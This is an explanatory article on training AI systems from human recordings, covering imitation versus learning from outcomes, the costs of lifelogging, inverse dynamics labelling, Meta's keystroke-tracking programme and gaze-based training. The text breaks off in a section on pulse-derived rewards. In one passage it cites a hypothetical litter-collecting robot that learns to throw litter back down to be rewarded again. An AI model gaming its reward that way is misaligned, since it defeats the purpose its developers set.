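# Learning from observed human behaviour: imitation versus learning from outcomes

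## What a recording of human behaviour contains and what can be learned from it

A computer system can learn to act from recordings of people acting. Engineers use this approach for cars, robots, office software and chatbots. They generally train the system either to do what the people did or to get results that score well. Many systems combine the two methods.

A driver is approaching a give-way line on a wet evening and means to turn right. A cyclist is coming from the left. A camera behind the windscreen can record the view, and the car's electronics can record the speed, steering angle and pedal pressure. A second camera can record where the driver looks, and a wristband can record the driver's pulse. If the equipment keeps running, the recording also contains what happened afterwards, such as whether the car stopped short of the line or over it, whether the cyclist had to swerve, and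 how long the trip took.

Stress or a heavy mental workload may not show on a driver's face, which is the argument for recording other signals as well as video. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) describes manD 1.0, a dataset that combines video of drivers with physiological signals, gaze, movement and data from the vehicle. *PhysioWave* (2025) describes MPDB, another driving dataset, which includes 59 channels of brain activity from people braking, turning and changing lanes in a simulator. In *PhysDrive*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) took physiological measurements in ordinary driving conditions without touching the driver.

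### The basic terms

The *situation* is what the driver was acting on at one moment, such as the road, the car's speed and the cyclist. In practice, a recording contains only the part of this that the sensors captured, and a single video frame is rarely enough. One frame doesn't show whether the cyclist is speeding up, and even a longer video of the road doesn't show where the driver is heading. Robot developers therefore often supply the recent history and a statement of the task along with the current view. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, includes all three in its definition of the training problem.

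The *action* is what the driver did in that situation. A developer can define it finely, as the pressure on the brake pedal over a tenth of a second, or coarsely, as "turn right".

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The driver has a policy in the sense that he would nearly always wait for this cyclist, and would wait for a more distant one perhaps half the time. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle at a crossroad, where the training data include the choice made, "turn right", but not how likely the other turn was. No single recording contains these probabilities, so training has to estimate them from many recordings.

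A *demonstrator* is a person whose behaviour a developer records and uses for training. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of the situations the demonstrator met and the actions they took, here the twenty seconds from first sight of the junction to the end of the turn. A bystander's phone video of the same turn is not a demonstration, because it shows the car moving but not how the driver used the pedals and steering wheel. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call such material "observations", and a system that learns from it has to work out how to act from the movement alone.

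The *horizon* is the number of successive actions in one episode of a task. If the system sets the pedals and the wheel ten times a second, the turn has a horizon of 200. If it only chooses between waiting and going, the horizon may be two or three.

A *reward* is a number that scores an action or its result, and training tries to raise it. The car's sensors don't supply this number, so somebody has to decide, for example, that a collision subtracts a thousand points and a minute's delay subtracts one, or find a way to derive the reward from what people do or prefer.

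### The action, the aim and the result

*Imitation learning* uses the recorded actions to train a policy to act as the demonstrators did. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, a model learns to predict the recorded action from the recorded situation, much as an image classifier learns to label photographs. The trained system, an *imitator*, brakes where the driver braked. Plain behaviour cloning ignores what happened after the turn and cannot tell the driver's good habits from his bad ones. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that the method assumes the demonstrator acts optimally. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis add that developers do not generally intend an imitator to outperform its demonstrator, though they also list some methods that try to.

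*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from behaviour which reward the demonstrators seem to have been pursuing, and a developer can then train a system to pursue that reward. Stanford University's *Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture notes on robotics, gives the example of a driver who shows how to cross a city quickly. Behaviour cloning amounts to memorising that the driver turned right at a particular intersection, which is little help at an intersection the driver never visited. A system that learns the driver's preference for roads with higher speed limits and no stop signs can look for such roads anywhere, and it may end up faster than the driver. However, many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero for every action fits, because it makes all ways of driving equally good, and a system that inferred this reward would have learned nothing from the demonstration.

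*Learning from outcomes* raises the probability of actions that led to more reward, whether or not people would have taken them. Reinforcement learning is the main family of methods. The system usually makes its own attempts, on the road or in a simulator, but *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that some methods can also learn from actions chosen by others, including human demonstrators. These methods can use the driver's recording as a list of actions and their results, although it contains no result for the braking he did not do. What the system learns also depends heavily on how reward is scored. The Stanford notes describe a robot that earns a reward for each piece of litter it collects, and that may learn to throw the litter back on the ground to collect it again.

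Suppose now that the driver always brakes late, hard and close to the line, and that he has never had a crash.

An imitator trained on a year of recordings of a driver who always brakes late will also brake late, because its training treats matching the driver as correct.

The aim a method infers from the driver's behaviour depends on how competent it assumes he is. If it assumes he is skilled at getting what he wants, his late braking is evidence that he values time over comfort, and a system with quicker reactions might brake even later to serve that aim. If it allows for habit and error, a simpler aim, to stop before the line and hit nobody, may explain his braking about as well, and a system with that aim could brake early.

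What a system learns from outcomes depends on which outcomes the developer chose to score. Suppose a driver brakes sometimes early and sometimes late at a junction, and has so far been lucky enough not to crash. If the score counts only crashes, all of his approaches get full marks, and nothing in the recordings favours early braking over late. Rewarding short journeys would favour late braking, while penalising hard deceleration would count against it. Because the recordings contain no crash, a score based only on crashes cannot reflect how close he came to one.

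The driver himself might prefer the early braking. The Stanford notes cite a 2017 experiment by Basu and colleagues in which people demonstrated good driving in a simulator and afterwards thought their own driving had been too aggressive. A faithful copy of those people would have driven in a way they disliked. The developer has to choose which lesson is the right one, because closer study of the recording won't settle it. Developers often make this decision when they choose a training method, without anyone having discussed it.

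### Where current AI systems stand

A language model is a policy in the sense given above. In Hanna's University of Wisconsin lecture, *Learning from Humans*, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training starts with imitation. Yang (2026), writing for a general audience in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, says ChatGPT learned from hundreds of billions of words taken from the internet and generates the most likely response to a prompt. Developers then train the model on example answers written by people, which is also imitation. After that, they train it on scores while keeping it close to the model they started from. The scores can come from a reward fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. Hanna shows that copying human answers is the same calculation as training on scores with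 every human answer given a score of one.

Robots and driving systems are trained with a different mix of imitation and learning from outcomes than language models, largely because a failed attempt can do more harm. A language model can produce a thousand bad answers in training without damaging anything. Gammelli and colleagues recommend considering reinforcement learning where attempts take few resources, for instance where a good simulator exists, and they warn that exploration can be expensive or unsafe for a robot working near people. *Physical AI* reports that recorded human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not. This doesn't show that demonstrations work better in general, since reinforcement learning has also succeeded in robot control. Developers of driving systems can record large numbers of ordinary drivers, but trial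 and error on the road could injure cyclists and others, so a simulator is the natural place for most of it.

### Recordings made for training and recordings made in passing

NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes two kinds of recording made in Karur, a town in southern India. In a textile factory, a camera recorded Shoba Kirubakaran's hands as she packed aprons into plastic wrapping. She had been recorded twice before, but it was the reporter who told her what the footage was for. At Objectways, a data company in the same town, young men filmed themselves using hand-held robot claws to screw lids on and off bottles. They repeated the movement about 100 times so that a robot could learn to do it with its own grippers.

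The men with the claws are making a purposeful recording, since demonstrating is their whole job. Kirubakaran's recording is incidental, a by-product of her job packing aprons.

Meta tried incidental recording on office work. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Its models were struggling with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Staff could help "simply by doing their daily work", according to a memo quoted in iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. Meta suspended it after an engineer found that people across the company could access the data, including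 private conversations. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) adds that Meta has not said whether it trained a model on the data.

The two kinds of recording differ in consent and also in the behaviour itself, because people act differently when they expect somebody to learn from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016) tested this with online participants who moved across a grid of coloured tiles. The participants knew which colours were safe and which would lose them points. Those with no audience took an efficient route to the goal. Those who expected another person to learn from their moves went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles where white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met.

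In a simpler experiment by the same group, the only thing to convey was the goal's location, which anyone could see once the participant arrived there. Even so, participants who were showing took the less ambiguous path more often than those who were just doing the task, on an average of 1.8 out of three trials compared with 1.05.

These experiments were small, with about sixty people each, and a tile grid is very different from a kitchen or a road, but the results bear directly on the choice of method. Ho and colleagues gave the tile paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, and it learned more about which tiles were safe from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it. The loops helped because the algorithm infers the aim behind a path. Behaviour cloning on the same paths would have produced a system that walks in loops. Developers face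 the same problem with recordings of a driving instructor who turns her whole head to check a mirror, because behaviour cloning would copy the exaggerated movement.

Many recordings now fall in between. Yang reports that Micro1, a Californian data company, sends contractors a head-mounted camera and a list of chores, and they record at least ten hours of video a week of themselves cooking and cleaning at home. The contractors are doing real chores, but they know that the footage is going to a robot developer. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that a startup, Memories.ai, has turned to gig workers for similar first-person video and has three leading AI laboratories among its customers.

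When recordings are made for training, the developer can pick the task, ask for another take, and have the demonstrator use the same kind of hand as the robot. Using the same hand helps because a robot often cannot execute the movements of a human body, and video of a human hand does not record how hard it grips. An Objectways employee told NPR that a robot trained on India's steel plates might grip an American ceramic one hard enough to smash it. However, these recordings contain what somebody thought to stage, probably with the demonstrator on their best behaviour, and few of the awkward situations that nobody planned.

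Incidental recordings are more likely to include those situations, as well as interruptions, shortcuts and other people's private business. They also include decisions whose reasons aren't recorded, such as a quota or a supervisor's instruction. Often the outcome is missing too, as in the video of the apron, which ends long before a customer opens the packet.

People who build or judge such a system face these questions in roughly the same order. The developer first collects many recordings and decides whether gaze, pulse and brain activity are worth adding. The recorded decisions then need a check for bias, because a good copy will reproduce it. Next, the developer trains the copy and lets it act on its own to find out where it goes wrong. Those failures are a common reason for turning to learning from outcomes. That method needs a score and can go wrong in other ways, so the developer has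 to choose between the two or combine them. The developer then tests whether the copy behaves like the people it learned from. The claim that imitation is safer is best left until last, because it depends on the answers to all the other questions.

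## Collecting behavioural recordings on a very large scale

The young men in Karur repeated a single movement about 100 times so that a robot could learn to screw on a lid. A system meant to act as a particular person would at any hour of the day needs a great many recordings of ordinary life. *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality*, a 2024 post on the internet forum LessWrong, proposes that a thousand volunteers each wear a camera for 14 hours a day, roughly all their waking hours, for five years. A model trained on the footage would predict what a volunteer does next from everything that volunteer had recorded before.

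Language models train mainly on web text, which shows a writer's finished sentences but not the drafts, thoughts or experience behind them. The same words can therefore have many explanations. The post argues that video of a whole life should leave fewer possible explanations. It also argues that copies of people would be safer than other AI systems, though this depends on how faithful the copies are.

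### What the plan would cost

Recording 1,000 volunteers for fourteen hours a day over five years would produce 25,550 hours of video per volunteer, or 25.55 million hours in total. Each volunteer would wear a small camera clipped to the shirt, with a cable to a battery and a cheap computer at the waist, which would upload the video whenever it found Wi-Fi. At 3 GB an hour, the whole collection would take up about 77 petabytes (77 million gigabytes).

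The post budgets $300 per device, $10 per terabyte of storage, and $300,000 for five years of recruitment, logistics and management. Devices cost $300,000 and storage $770,000, bringing the total to about $1.37 million, or roughly five cents per hour of video.

The figure is this low because the budget leaves out some costs. It pays for only one copy of the data, although hard drives fail and nobody can record the lost days again. A second copy would cost another $770,000 and bring the total to $2.14 million, above the post's $2 million ceiling for the project. The management budget is $60,000 a year, or $60 per volunteer, for finding 1,000 people and keeping their equipment running. The budget includes no money for replacing cameras worn daily for years.

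Uploading the 42 GB that each volunteer produces a day would also take eight hours every night on a home connection, at about 12 megabits per second. Meta's recording of its employees' screens caused similar trouble on a smaller scale. Jacobs reports in *Meta's AI training effort is capturing employee emails and browsing history* that some employees said the software used up a month's home internet allowance in a few days.

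The largest omission from the original budget is pay, which at $10 an hour would add about $255 million, more than 180 times that budget. The post raises the possibility of giving volunteers a share in any commercial venture instead, but a share that may turn out to be worthless is a weak reason to wear a camera for five years.

Some volunteers will leave, and the post lists the dropout rate among its open questions. Suppose a fifth of the remaining volunteers leave at the end of each year. The number of people recording would then fall from 1,000 in the first year to 800, 640, 512 and about 410 in the fifth. The collection would total about 17.2 million hours, a third less than planned, and only those 410 or so people would have the unbroken five-year record that the plan relies on.

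### Why more hours do not replace more people

Even the full 25.55 million hours would come from only 1,000 people. How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to learn.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often drivers in general wait at a give-way line for a cyclist at a certain distance. The developer has recordings of 1,000 drivers, each at 5,000 such junctions. Some drivers nearly always wait, while others rarely do. After a few hundred junctions, the developer knows which kind a particular driver is, and the next few thousand reveal very little about other drivers.

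Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations per person, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two observations of the same person. ρ is also the share of the total variation that comes from lasting differences between people. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations, each from a different person, that would estimate the average equally well.

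With 5,000 observations per person and a correlation of 0.05 between observations from the same person, the design effect is 1 + 4,999 × 0.05, or about 251. Five million observations then carry about as much information as 20,000 independent ones. The correlation of 0.05 is only an example, and a low one, since it means 95% of the variation occurs within each person's behaviour.

The reason becomes clearer when the uncertainty is split into two parts. For n people and a total variance of σ², the variance of the estimated average is

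(σ² / n) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / m]

More observations per person shrink the second term in the brackets but not the first, which reflects chance variation in who took part. Only including more people can reduce that variation. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.05, the recordings are equivalent to at most 1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000 independent observations, however many are made.

| People | Observations per person | Total observations | Equivalent independent observations |
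|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 16,800 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 | 19,900 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000,000 | 39,800 |

A hundred observations per person give more than four-fifths of the value that 5,000 give. Doubling the recording time after that adds almost nothing, while doubling the number of people doubles the value of the data. The formula also assumes that participants are a random sample. People willing to film their lives for five years are not a random sample, and recording the same volunteers for longer won't correct for that.

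For other purposes the number of people matters less. The post's main aim is to predict one volunteer, so the developer needs another year of recordings of that same person. Extra hours also help with things that hardly differ between people, such as what happens when somebody tips a full mug or how a menu opens on a screen. If the correlation were 0.001 instead of 0.05, the same five million observations would carry as much information as about 830,000 independent ones.

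### Working out actions that nobody recorded

Videos often lack the actions that imitation needs, however many people take part. A screen recording shows a document growing longer but not which keys were pressed, and a video of a hand doesn't show how hard it grips.

Hiring people to supply the actions by hand is slow and expensive. A developer can instead train an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers each action from the situations before and after it. This is easier than imitation, just as it is easier to tell that a typist pressed "K" once the letter appears on the screen than to predict which key they will press next. The developer therefore needs recorded actions for only a small part of the collection and can use the model to fill in the rest.

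The method predates the current interest in office software. OpenAI's Video PreTraining project used it at scale for Minecraft, starting from a small amount of labelled play, and trained an agent that used six seconds of video at a time. In 2026 Standard Intelligence, a small San Francisco company, applied it to general computer use and described the resulting model, FDM-1, in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*.

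The company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings that contractors had labelled with key presses and mouse movements. That model then labelled 11 million hours of video. The company trained FDM-1 on a portion of this video to predict the next key press or mouse movement from the frames and actions so far. This last step is behaviour cloning, except that most of the actions were inferred by a model rather than recorded.

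Labelling the actions in a video correctly often requires looking ahead. When somebody copies text, the screen may not show any sign of it until they paste, perhaps minutes later. The inverse dynamics model therefore receives a whole stretch of video with the actions blanked out. It fills in the actions it is most confident about, uses them to infer the others, and repeats this until it has labelled them all.

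Standard Intelligence found that models trained on the inferred labels did better than models trained on the contractors' data on tests of hitting targets with the mouse, remembering symbols and operating on-screen controls. On typing and verbal tests, they still improved, but more slowly than models trained on the contractors' data, which the company attributes to errors in the inferred labels. This seems plausible, because a click that is a few pixels off can still land on the button, while a single wrong letter misspells a word.

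The company ran these tests itself, and they don't separate the effect of label quality from the effect of video quantity. Models trained on the contractors' data got through all of it early and then had to repeat the same recordings. The inferred labels' advantage may come partly from having more video.

Outsiders can examine smaller models of the same kind. The published model *Generalist-IDM-1B*, from open-world-agents, infers keyboard and mouse actions in games. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* does the same for ordinary work on Apple computers, using ten screenshots at a time. Its developers evaluated it on 44 clips that they had checked by hand. Such models infer actions only from images, so they cannot detect a key press that changes nothing on the screen or the strength of a grip.

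The collections differ enormously in size, and the largest is not open to inspection.

| Collection | Hours | Where the actions come from | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned first-person video in *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality* | 25.55 million | Not recorded separately | Nothing collected |
| Full screen-recording collection of Standard Intelligence | 11 million | Inferred by a model | No data release announced |
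| Contractors' recordings of Standard Intelligence | 40,000 | Labelled by contractors | No data release announced |
| D2E, play from 29 PC games, used by open-world-agents | 267 | Recorded with the video | The model trained on it |

The organisations reported all of these figures themselves, and an hour doesn't mean the same thing in each row. Standard Intelligence puts the largest open dataset of computer actions at under 20 hours of full-speed video, which is why it turned to inferred labels. The lifelogging post cites about 200 years, or 1.75 million hours, of general video without recorded actions used for the video generator Stable Video Diffusion.

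Paid first-person recording grows more slowly than the lifelogging plan assumes. Micro1 asks its contractors for at least ten hours a week, and at that minimum, 1,000 people would need 49 years to record 25.55 million hours.

### What goes wrong in long recordings

When a developer records actions separately from the video, the two have to be aligned in time. The camera and the keyboard log usually run on different clocks. Two inexpensive clocks that drift apart by 20 parts per million will differ by a second after 14 hours, which is 30 frames of ordinary video. If the keyboard log runs late, the letter "K" is already on the screen when the log shows the key being pressed. A model trained on this data learns to press keys whose result it can already see. It will do well on the recordings but fail in use, where the letter doesn't appear until the model types it. Developers can prevent this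 by sending all the devices a shared signal several times a day and using it to correct the timestamps afterwards.

Lag while a model is in use can cause the same kind of mismatch. The recordings used to train FDM-1 contained no lag between the screen and the person using it, so Standard Intelligence had to keep the lag very short when the model was in control. It placed the machines in the same region and reduced the lag from screen to action to 11 milliseconds.

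Most of a day is also uneventful, and processing the empty hours takes a lot of computation. One reader of the lifelogging post replied that most video recording is useless at present because it contains so little information, and that a text description could replace it, which goes too far for anyone who wants to learn how people move. Standard Intelligence estimates that ordinary models use a million tokens, the units in which they process data, on one minute of screen video. Its own method fits an hour and 40 minutes into the same number by using few tokens for a still screen and more for scrolling text. At that rate, 25.55 million hours would come to about 15 trillion tokens. Video from a camera on a walking person may not compress nearly as well, because it changes in every frame.

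Idle periods can also distort training. If a volunteer sits still for 95% of the recorded seconds, a model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no movement", without learning anything useful. Developers can cut the idle periods or give them less weight, but a pause is sometimes a decision, as when a driver waits for a cyclist.

Rare events have the opposite problem. Something that happens to each person once in five years would occur about 1,000 times in the full collection, or about 670 times with the dropouts described above. That may be enough to learn from if the events resemble each other, but kitchen fires and road accidents mostly don't. A paramedic among the volunteers might record hundreds of emergencies, but they would all show how the same person handles them. People also often switch the camera off during the worst moments of their lives. The post raises the question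 of how much a volunteer can withhold before the data lose their value, and the answer will depend heavily on what they withhold.

The recordings also leave out what people think. Suppose a volunteer opens the fridge, looks inside and closes it again. She may have been checking the milk, or she may have changed her mind about eating. The video is consistent with both, and a model that picks the wrong explanation will predict the wrong thing when she next goes shopping. The post says that video doesn't capture thoughts directly but should reflect far more of them than web text does, though it gives no experimental evidence for this. It mentions continuous brain scanning as a richer source but rules it out because scanners are expensive, have poor resolution and would keep people from living normally, though wearable sensors may provide some of the missing information.

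### Deletion requests and bystanders

Volunteers may later want their recordings deleted. The post leaves open whether they should have that right and how many would use it. Deletions could shrink the collection more than dropouts do. If everyone who left before the fifth year also had their recordings deleted, about 10.5 million hours would remain instead of 17.2 million.

Deleting one person's 77 terabytes is simple enough if the organisation knows where every copy is. Removing their influence from a trained model is much harder and may require retraining it without their data. An organisation that promises deletion therefore has to say whether the promise covers only the stored video, or also the files made from it and the models.

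A volunteer's camera also records people who never chose to be recorded, such as her children, her colleagues and the people at the next table. Even one new face a day per volunteer would add up to 1.8 million appearances over five years. The law on recording in public with only the camera wearer's consent differs between countries and between US states, and the post proposes choosing volunteers partly by where they live. In a reply to a reader, its author called US law generally lenient and was more worried about privacy, whatever the law allows.

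Blurring the bystanders is only a partial solution, because the volunteer was often responding to them, and hiding a face can remove the reason for what she did next. Asking for consent also has a drawback, because a conversation that begins with a question about filming is not quite the ordinary conversation the developer wanted.

Recordings taken from the internet raise a related problem of consent. Standard Intelligence points to the millions of hours of film editing, programming and game play that people have put online, but publishing their work doesn't mean they agreed to let a company train a system to do it.

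### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta tried to avoid the difficulty of finding volunteers by recording its own workers. In April 2026 it began recording the keystrokes and screens of its US staff under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* reports that the software ran on an approved list of work applications and websites, including Gmail, Google Chat and programming tools. It recorded temporary workers as well as permanent employees, but did not run on their phones. Meta said it would use the data only to train AI models and not to judge anybody's performance.

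Recordings of real work are attractive because they include things going wrong. In TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* (2026), Kayne McGladrey of the engineers' association IEEE gives the example of a window that moves or changes size while somebody is using it. Artificially generated data lack people's unpredictable responses to such surprises.

A pop-up asked employees to switch the software on, but they could not refuse. The most popular comment under the announcement asked how to opt out. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that there was "no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop". The programme's purpose added to employees' concern. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Bosworth described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta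 was also laying off about a tenth of its workforce, and some employees suspected they were training their replacements.

It soon emerged that the software recorded more than mouse clicks. Jacobs, citing documents seen by Reuters, reports that it covered more than 200 applications and websites. It also captured emails and chat messages that colleagues abroad had sent to people in the US. Meta confirmed this in an internal document and said it had notified those colleagues. Like the people at the next table, they were bystanders. They knew about the recording but could avoid it only by not writing to their colleagues in the US. Employees who examined the software also claimed that it logged code changes, browsing history and copied text. A Meta spokesman called these claims "fundamentally inaccurate" but did not respond to the technical details.

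The legal weight of notice and consent varies from place to place. According to TechTarget, California, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring. Under European data protection law, an employee's consent rarely counts as freely given, because refusing an employer can have bad consequences for the employee. An employer there can't safely rely on consent, even if every employee clicks "yes".

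Opposition grew through May. The petition warned of "the potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure", as Straight Arrow News' *Private data leaked after Meta tracks employees’ keystrokes to train AI* reports. Other objections concerned passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. By early June the petition had more than 1,500 signatures. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to an internal memo cited by Toohey (2026) in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. The organisers still demanded that Meta scrap the programme.

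Bosworth later gave a different account of this concession. In an interview covered in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, he said that staff could pause for as long as they liked. His technical reason was that the programme was collecting too much similar data: "Variance is far more important than a high volume of the same thing." The design effect supports his general point, though variety can come from different tasks as well as from different people. But this may not be why Meta changed the rules, since the change followed weeks of protest.

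The breach that the petition had warned of came within weeks. Outlook Business (2026) reports that Meta learned of a security flaw on 18 June and that its first attempt to fix it failed. The company paused the programme on Monday 22 June (Washenko, 2026). According to an internal notice quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, the breach exposed 45,000 database tables, including "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data". Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5 (least severe), according to Quartz (2026), and the recording had not yet stopped for every employee by that Monday afternoon.

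Meta said at the start of an investigation that it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, which does not establish that nobody had. Bosworth said that a researcher working with the data had put a processed version in the wrong place, and that there had been no outside intrusion. Earlier he had assured a security engineer that the data were "tightly controlled". The mistake also shows why deletion is hard to guarantee, because researchers make new files from the original recordings, and limiting access to the originals does not protect those files.

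Accounts differ on whether Meta benefited from the data. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, citing Business Insider, reports that a Meta manager said in July that the company had not used the data to train its latest models. At a staff meeting the same month, Bosworth reportedly said the data had been more useful than Meta expected. Both statements can be true, for instance if researchers experimented with the data but kept it out of the models Meta released. Bosworth's remark is harder to reconcile with his complaint that the programme collected too much of the same thing. Neither statement covers models that Meta might train later.

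In mid-September 2026, Business Standard described the programme as still suspended but not cancelled. Meta has indicated that taking part would be optional if it resumed the programme. The recordings would then cover only employees who agreed to take part, who may work differently from the colleagues who signed the petition.

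## Adding recordings of gaze, heart rate and brain activity

An eye tracker could show whether the volunteer who opened the fridge and closed it again had looked at the milk or at last night's cake. A pulse sensor or electrodes on her scalp might indicate her state at that moment, though much less precisely. Whether these signals help a system behave like her depends on how reliable they are and how the developer uses them in training.

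### What each signal measures

| Signal | What the equipment measures | Typical delay after an event | Common sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Where the eyes are pointing | About a fifth of a second | Blinks, drifting calibration |
| Pulse | Blood in a fingertip at each heartbeat | A few seconds | Movement, exercise, cold hands |
| Skin conductance | Sweat, through its effect on a tiny electric current | One to several seconds | Heat, movement, loose contacts |
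| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltages at electrodes on the scalp | A small fraction of a second | Blinks, jaw and neck muscles, slow drift |
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Changes in blood oxygen in each part of the brain | About five seconds to the peak | Head movement, breathing |

Gaze is the most precise of these signals. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Atari-HEAD*, tracked people's eyes 1,000 times a second while they played Atari video games. The average tracking error at the end of a session was 0.40 degrees, or about half a centimetre on a screen 65 cm wide. However, people can notice things at the edge of their vision without looking at them, and they can stare at something while thinking about something else.

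Pulse and skin conductance show how aroused a person is but not why. A near miss, a good song and a flight of stairs can all produce a similar reading.

EEG tracks the timing of brain activity closely but locates it poorly, because the skull spreads the voltages out. fMRI locates activity well but tracks its timing poorly. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, adds that EEG is cheap and portable, while fMRI requires the person to lie still in a scanner. A driver can wear an EEG cap in a real car, but fMRI can only record simulated driving.

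### Gaze as an extra input

A developer can give the policy a recorded signal, such as gaze, along with the image of the situation. When the system acts on its own, there is no person whose gaze can be recorded, so the developer first trains a separate model to predict where a person would look, and then gives those predictions to the policy.

Zhang and colleagues recorded the gaze of four amateur players across 20 games and 117 hours of play. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, so each recorded action matched the picture on screen. At normal speed, people take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so the recorded action is a response to a picture from about 17 frames earlier. The policy received both the whole picture and a copy masked to keep the parts where a player would probably look. It predicted the players' actions 7% better on average than plain behaviour cloning,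 and it scored higher in 19 of the 20 games, with an average gain of 115%.

About half of that average comes from one game, Breakout, where the score rose by 1,138%. Without Breakout, the average gain would be roughly 60%.

The gain shrank further in *GABRIL*, where Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tried the same design on 1,160 minutes of play they had recorded in 15 games. The two-picture policy beat plain behaviour cloning by only 3.5% on average and did slightly worse in Breakout. Another method, which adds the gaze map to the picture as an extra layer, did 11.8% worse than plain cloning.

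Banayeeanzade and colleagues made their own recordings because plain cloning worked badly on the Atari-HEAD data. They thought the players in that dataset might have played poorly, but this is hard to reconcile with the scores Zhang and colleagues report, which matched or beat world records in eight games. Perhaps players who can pause before every move play well in a way that is difficult to copy.

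A robot can use a person's gaze while it works if that person stays involved. In *Gaze2Act* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy uses live gaze from an operator wearing camera glasses.

### A signal the model must predict

The developer can also leave the input alone and train the model to predict the signal as well as the action. Training then tries to make this number, the *loss*, as small as possible:

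loss = −log π(a|s) + λ‖g(h(s)) − b‖²

The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning. Here s is the situation, a is the action the demonstrator took, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy assigns to that action. The negative logarithm is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

The second term measures the error in predicting the recording. The model turns the situation into a list of internal numbers, h(s), which it uses to choose its action. A small additional component, g, predicts the recording from the same numbers. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between this prediction and b, the actual recording from that moment. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much these errors count compared with errors in the action.

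Both predictions depend on h(s), so h(s) has to contain information about whatever the person was responding to. After training, the developer can discard g, and the finished system needs no eye tracker.

The brake light on a car's dashboard is lit in nearly every recording of braking, so a model trained on those recordings could learn to brake when the light comes on, even though the light is a result of braking. The driver is watching the road and a cyclist. Training the model to predict the driver's gaze as well might lead it to represent the road and the cyclist instead of the light.

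Banayeeanzade and colleagues used this loss with a map of the player's gaze as b. Their system beat plain cloning by 13.0% on average, though it did worse in three of the 15 games. They then drew the player's previous action on the screen, as a distraction like the brake light. Their system's advantage over plain cloning grew to 27.1%, while the two-picture design's advantage was 8.0%. In two games they tried using only a fifth of the gaze recordings, and the method still worked reasonably well.

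*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on real robots. Twenty people operated robot arms by remote control while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the robot's camera feed. The policy was trained to match its attention, meaning the weight it gave to each part of the picture, to the operator's gaze. Like the formula in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the one used here measures the mismatch between two distributions instead of squared differences. Over 18 tasks, with 100 attempts at each, average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%.

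On six of these tasks, Pani and colleagues also replaced the operators' gaze with other targets.

| What the policy's attention had to match | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 59.5% |
| Every part of the picture equally | 49.5% |
| The centre of the picture | 55.5% |
| Gaze estimated by existing software | 67.2% |
| The operators' recorded gaze | 73.5% |

Just over half of the 14-point gain therefore did not require recording the operators' eyes. A developer with a tight budget might reasonably leave out eye recording.

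The weight λ also has to be chosen carefully. The best value was 0.001. At 0.01 the average fell slightly below that of ordinary training, and at 10 it fell to 38.0%, presumably because the policy was learning to match the operator's gaze at the expense of the operator's actions.

Researchers can use brain recordings as b in the same way. Donoso cites 2025 studies that improved language and audio models with recordings from as few as six or eight people. Those studies concern how well a model handles meaning, and improving that doesn't necessarily make the model better at copying a person's decisions.

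### A predicted pulse as a reward

A bodily signal can also supply the reward in learning from outcomes. McDuff and Kapoor (2018) tried this with a simulated car in *Visceral Machines*. Crashes are rare and come too late to show which action caused them, but a driver tenses up before a crash, and often when no crash follows.

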